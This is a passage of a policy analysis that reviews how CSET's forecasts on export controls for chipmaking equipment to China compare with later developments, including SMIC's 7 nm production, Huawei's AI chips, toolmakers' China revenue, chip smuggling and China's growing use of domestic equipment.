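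CSET had called it "not impossible" for China to catch up, and the prototype also supports its account of how imported components, copying and returning engineers might help. Sources in the EUV project said it would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. The machine reportedly contains parts from older ASML equipment and from second-hand markets, and about 100 recent graduates work on taking components apart and copying them.

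CSET's original estimate rested on weaker evidence than its record suggests. The AI Futures Project points out that CSET's 2021 survey on the subject covered only seven experts and used vague wording. But a long delay was a fairly safe prediction for anyone who knew how long ASML had taken, so CSET deserves more credit for identifying ways around the delay than for predicting it.

### SMIC, Huawei and the memory makers

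The forecast for Chinese fabs has been much less accurate. Khan expected controls at 16 nm and below to leave China struggling to maintain its minimal capacity and unable to build more. Instead, SMIC moved on to 7 nm. Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm SMIC processor in August 2023, and Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* describes SMIC's engineers working around the clock to expand 14 nm and 7 nm production.

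This is consistent with CSET's technical analysis, which had said immersion scanners could reach 7 nm. SMIC already owned such scanners, and its suppliers kept delivering and servicing equipment that Khan had wanted them to withhold. Khan had observed in an endnote that Chinese fabs were stockpiling machines. His most pessimistic prediction, that the fabs would lose capacity as their machines wore out, depended on repairs ending, and he called it speculative.

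Full controls would probably have reduced the number of 7 nm chips more than they would have delayed the first one, because engineers can develop a process with a few scanners but need many for mass production. CSET paid little attention to this difference in its papers. It treated the controls as a limit on new fabs and said less about what engineers might do with the machines already in place.

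Huawei's AI chips show how hard it is to separate the two. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, AEI, 2026) forecasts that China's several hundred DUV machines will be able to print millions of high-end dies in 2026. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits, and Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two.

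Kessler's estimate was for finished chips, while Fedasiuk and Torres inferred how many dies the machines could print. Many dies fail, and the rest need high-bandwidth memory that China has trouble obtaining. Each estimate also supports its source's position, since Kessler was defending existing controls and Fedasiuk and Torres want tighter ones. Even so, if Fedasiuk and Torres's estimate is roughly right, Chinese production has grown quickly, and CSET's expectation that capacity would stay frozen is badly wrong today.

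Yields, the share of dies that work, were still low in February 2025, when the Financial Times reported that about 40 per cent of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from 20 per cent a year before. Some of Huawei's supply was also made outside China. Gregory Allen reported for CSIS, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for Huawei through intermediaries. A count of Huawei's chips therefore overstates what SMIC could make, and the TSMC dies show that the ban on foreign manufacture had been evaded on a large scale.

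Both leading Chinese memory makers passed the limits in the 2022 rule. By early 2025 TechInsights had found DRAM from CXMT at about 16 nm, against a limit of 18 nm, and flash memory from YMTC with about 270 layers, against a limit of 128. CSET had not forecast memory separately, but its general prediction about advanced fabs was wrong here too. Some of the difference from logic chips arises because flash relies less on lithography. Flash makers increase capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which depends on etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are stronger.

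### What happened to the toolmakers' sales

CSET predicted that revenue would fall briefly and then recover. Its *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* repeated that strict controls "would not cause long-term harm" to equipment makers, because the fabs China could not build would open in other countries.

The predicted brief fall did not happen. China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached a record $51.1 billion in 2025, according to Chinese trade statistics analysed by Silverado (2026), a Washington think tank. Khan had based his estimate of the industry's losses on a forecast that China would spend $13.2 billion on fab equipment in 2021. The five largest foreign suppliers had combined Chinese sales of $38 billion in 2024, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). China's share of revenue at all three companies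 below was higher than in Khan's brief.

| Company | Share of revenue from China, Khan's 2021 brief | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | 18% | 44% |
| ASML | 15% | 36% |
| Applied Materials | 29% | 36% |

The toolmakers avoided losses because China kept buying, not for the reason Khan had given. Chinese companies were stockpiling machines and building fabs for older chips. The House committee found that each of the five suppliers more than doubled the share of its revenue from Chinese state-owned companies between 2022 and 2024. State spending on this scale suggests that the controls scared the Chinese government into buying early.

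Khan's own reason may now get a better test. TrendForce's *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026) reports that ASML's revenue from China is falling while high demand elsewhere keeps its orders secure. Khan expected something close to this, though much of the demand comes from an AI chip boom he could not have counted on. Western and Japanese makers of other equipment are in a weaker position because Chinese rivals are taking their sales of tools for older nodes.

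American companies may have lost more than Japanese and Dutch ones. The United States supplied 23 per cent of China's equipment imports in 2016 and 9 per cent in 2025. That fall overstates the loss, because trade statistics record where a machine comes from and American toolmakers also manufacture in Singapore and other countries. McGuire nevertheless told Congress that the weaker allied controls were moving market share away from American firms, the harm Khan had expected from controls that other suppliers did not match.

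### Allied cooperation and Chinese retaliation

Khan expected the Dutch and Japanese to cooperate more readily once the United States restricted its own machines. Both agreed to cooperate within months of the October 2022 rule, and Estevez's "down payment" looks reasonable in hindsight. This sequence is only moderate evidence for Khan's reasoning, because Washington had been asking the Dutch to restrict scanners since 2019 and could have threatened to apply its rules to foreign machines.

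Acting first also had a drawback that Khan had warned about. The American limits on Chinese fabs covered spare parts and servicing from the start, while the allied measures concentrated on listed machines. Nobody created the seven-member forum he had proposed, so each country still writes and enforces its own controls. It is impossible to tell from the result whether waiting would have produced a better agreement or none.

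The brief was less successful on China's response and underestimated how much Washington would give up to get the materials China restricted. Khan named rare earths and gallium as materials that China might withhold, but rated the gallium risk only moderate and noted that Beijing had not yet substantially restricted exports. China began licensing gallium and germanium exports in 2023. In 2025 its rare earth controls had a much greater effect, and the Trump administration lifted its restrictions on chip design software and suspended the ownership rule after China agreed to ease its own controls.

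### Slower chip production or faster substitution

The main evidence that the controls slowed China comes from lithography. CNAS (2025) called the denial of EUV machines "remarkably successful" because it forced China into years of expensive reverse engineering, but warned that Chinese fabs were buying and upgrading older scanners. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, reached a similar judgement by comparing Chinese and foreign abilities at each step of production. It found that China had matched foreign equipment only in simpler work such as packaging and testing, and relied on stockpiled imports for lithography.

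These assessments support the claim that equipment controls limited China's production of AI chips. They are weaker evidence of how many AI chips China has, because smuggling added to the supply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts.

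SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If an H100 with its share of the server and cooling needs about 1.4 kilowatts, that is equivalent to around a million H100s. This would be about five times the number of chips Kessler said Huawei could make in 2025, although the smuggled total built up over several years. Any estimate of an illegal trade is uncertain, but even half that number would mean smuggling had undone a good part of what the chip ban was meant to achieve.

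Critics argue that the controls have strengthened Chinese toolmakers. According to a CSIS analysis reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2024), unilateral American limits "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American equipment because Chinese fabs no longer trust American suppliers, even for machines they are still allowed to buy, and so design production lines around Chinese, Japanese or European ones.

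Chinese fabs' purchases of domestic equipment fit this argument. According to China's semiconductor industry association, Chinese equipment made up 35 per cent of the fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. Caixin Global gives a lower figure, 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2025, probably because it counts differently, but either figure is a large increase in a short period.

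CSET concluded that the controls it had recommended had accelerated the replacement of foreign machines with Chinese ones and had "almost certainly" helped raise demand for Chinese machines. In its July 2025 data, Chinese companies' share of the world market rose between 2019 and 2024 from 2 to 7 per cent in deposition equipment and from under 3 to almost 9 per cent in etching and cleaning equipment. Their share in machines for polishing wafers flat rose from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to almost 11 per cent in 2023, the first full year of the controls.

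World market shares somewhat exaggerate this effect. Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home, so their share of the world market grows whenever China buys a larger part of the world's equipment, even if Chinese fabs are no more willing to use domestic machines than before. CSET's data do not record where each machine was sold, so the exaggeration cannot be removed.

China's effort to replace foreign chipmaking equipment also began long before 2022. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* quotes official targets from 2015 for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's equipment for 90 to 32 nm production before 2020. They fell far short, judging by the 10 per cent share in about 2022. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* traces the priority on lithography to an even earlier national science plan. The rapid growth that followed the controls suggests that they gave Chinese fabs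 a reason to act on an ambition that already existed.

The two findings are compatible. Chinese toolmakers have advanced fastest in polishing, etching and some kinds of deposition, and hardly at all in lithography or atomic layer deposition, where China had under 1 per cent of the market in 2024. A Chinese fab needs domestic versions of all these machines to make advanced chips without foreign help. Until China has a good immersion lithography scanner of its own, replacing other foreign machines with Chinese ones mostly costs foreign companies money and makes any later controls on those machines less useful.

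Carrick Flynn also warned in 2020 that broad controls on AI chips, imposed before equipment controls were in place, would push China to build its own. American Affairs describes two rival groups of Chinese toolmakers, one led by Huawei, and says that competition in AI and the need to replace Nvidia increasingly drive their work, which supports Flynn's warning. But when Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip, as the NSC had told the Treasury in 2022 that it would. By then the chip ban had been in force for almost three years, so Beijing's response doesn't show whether it would have done the same if sales had never stopped.
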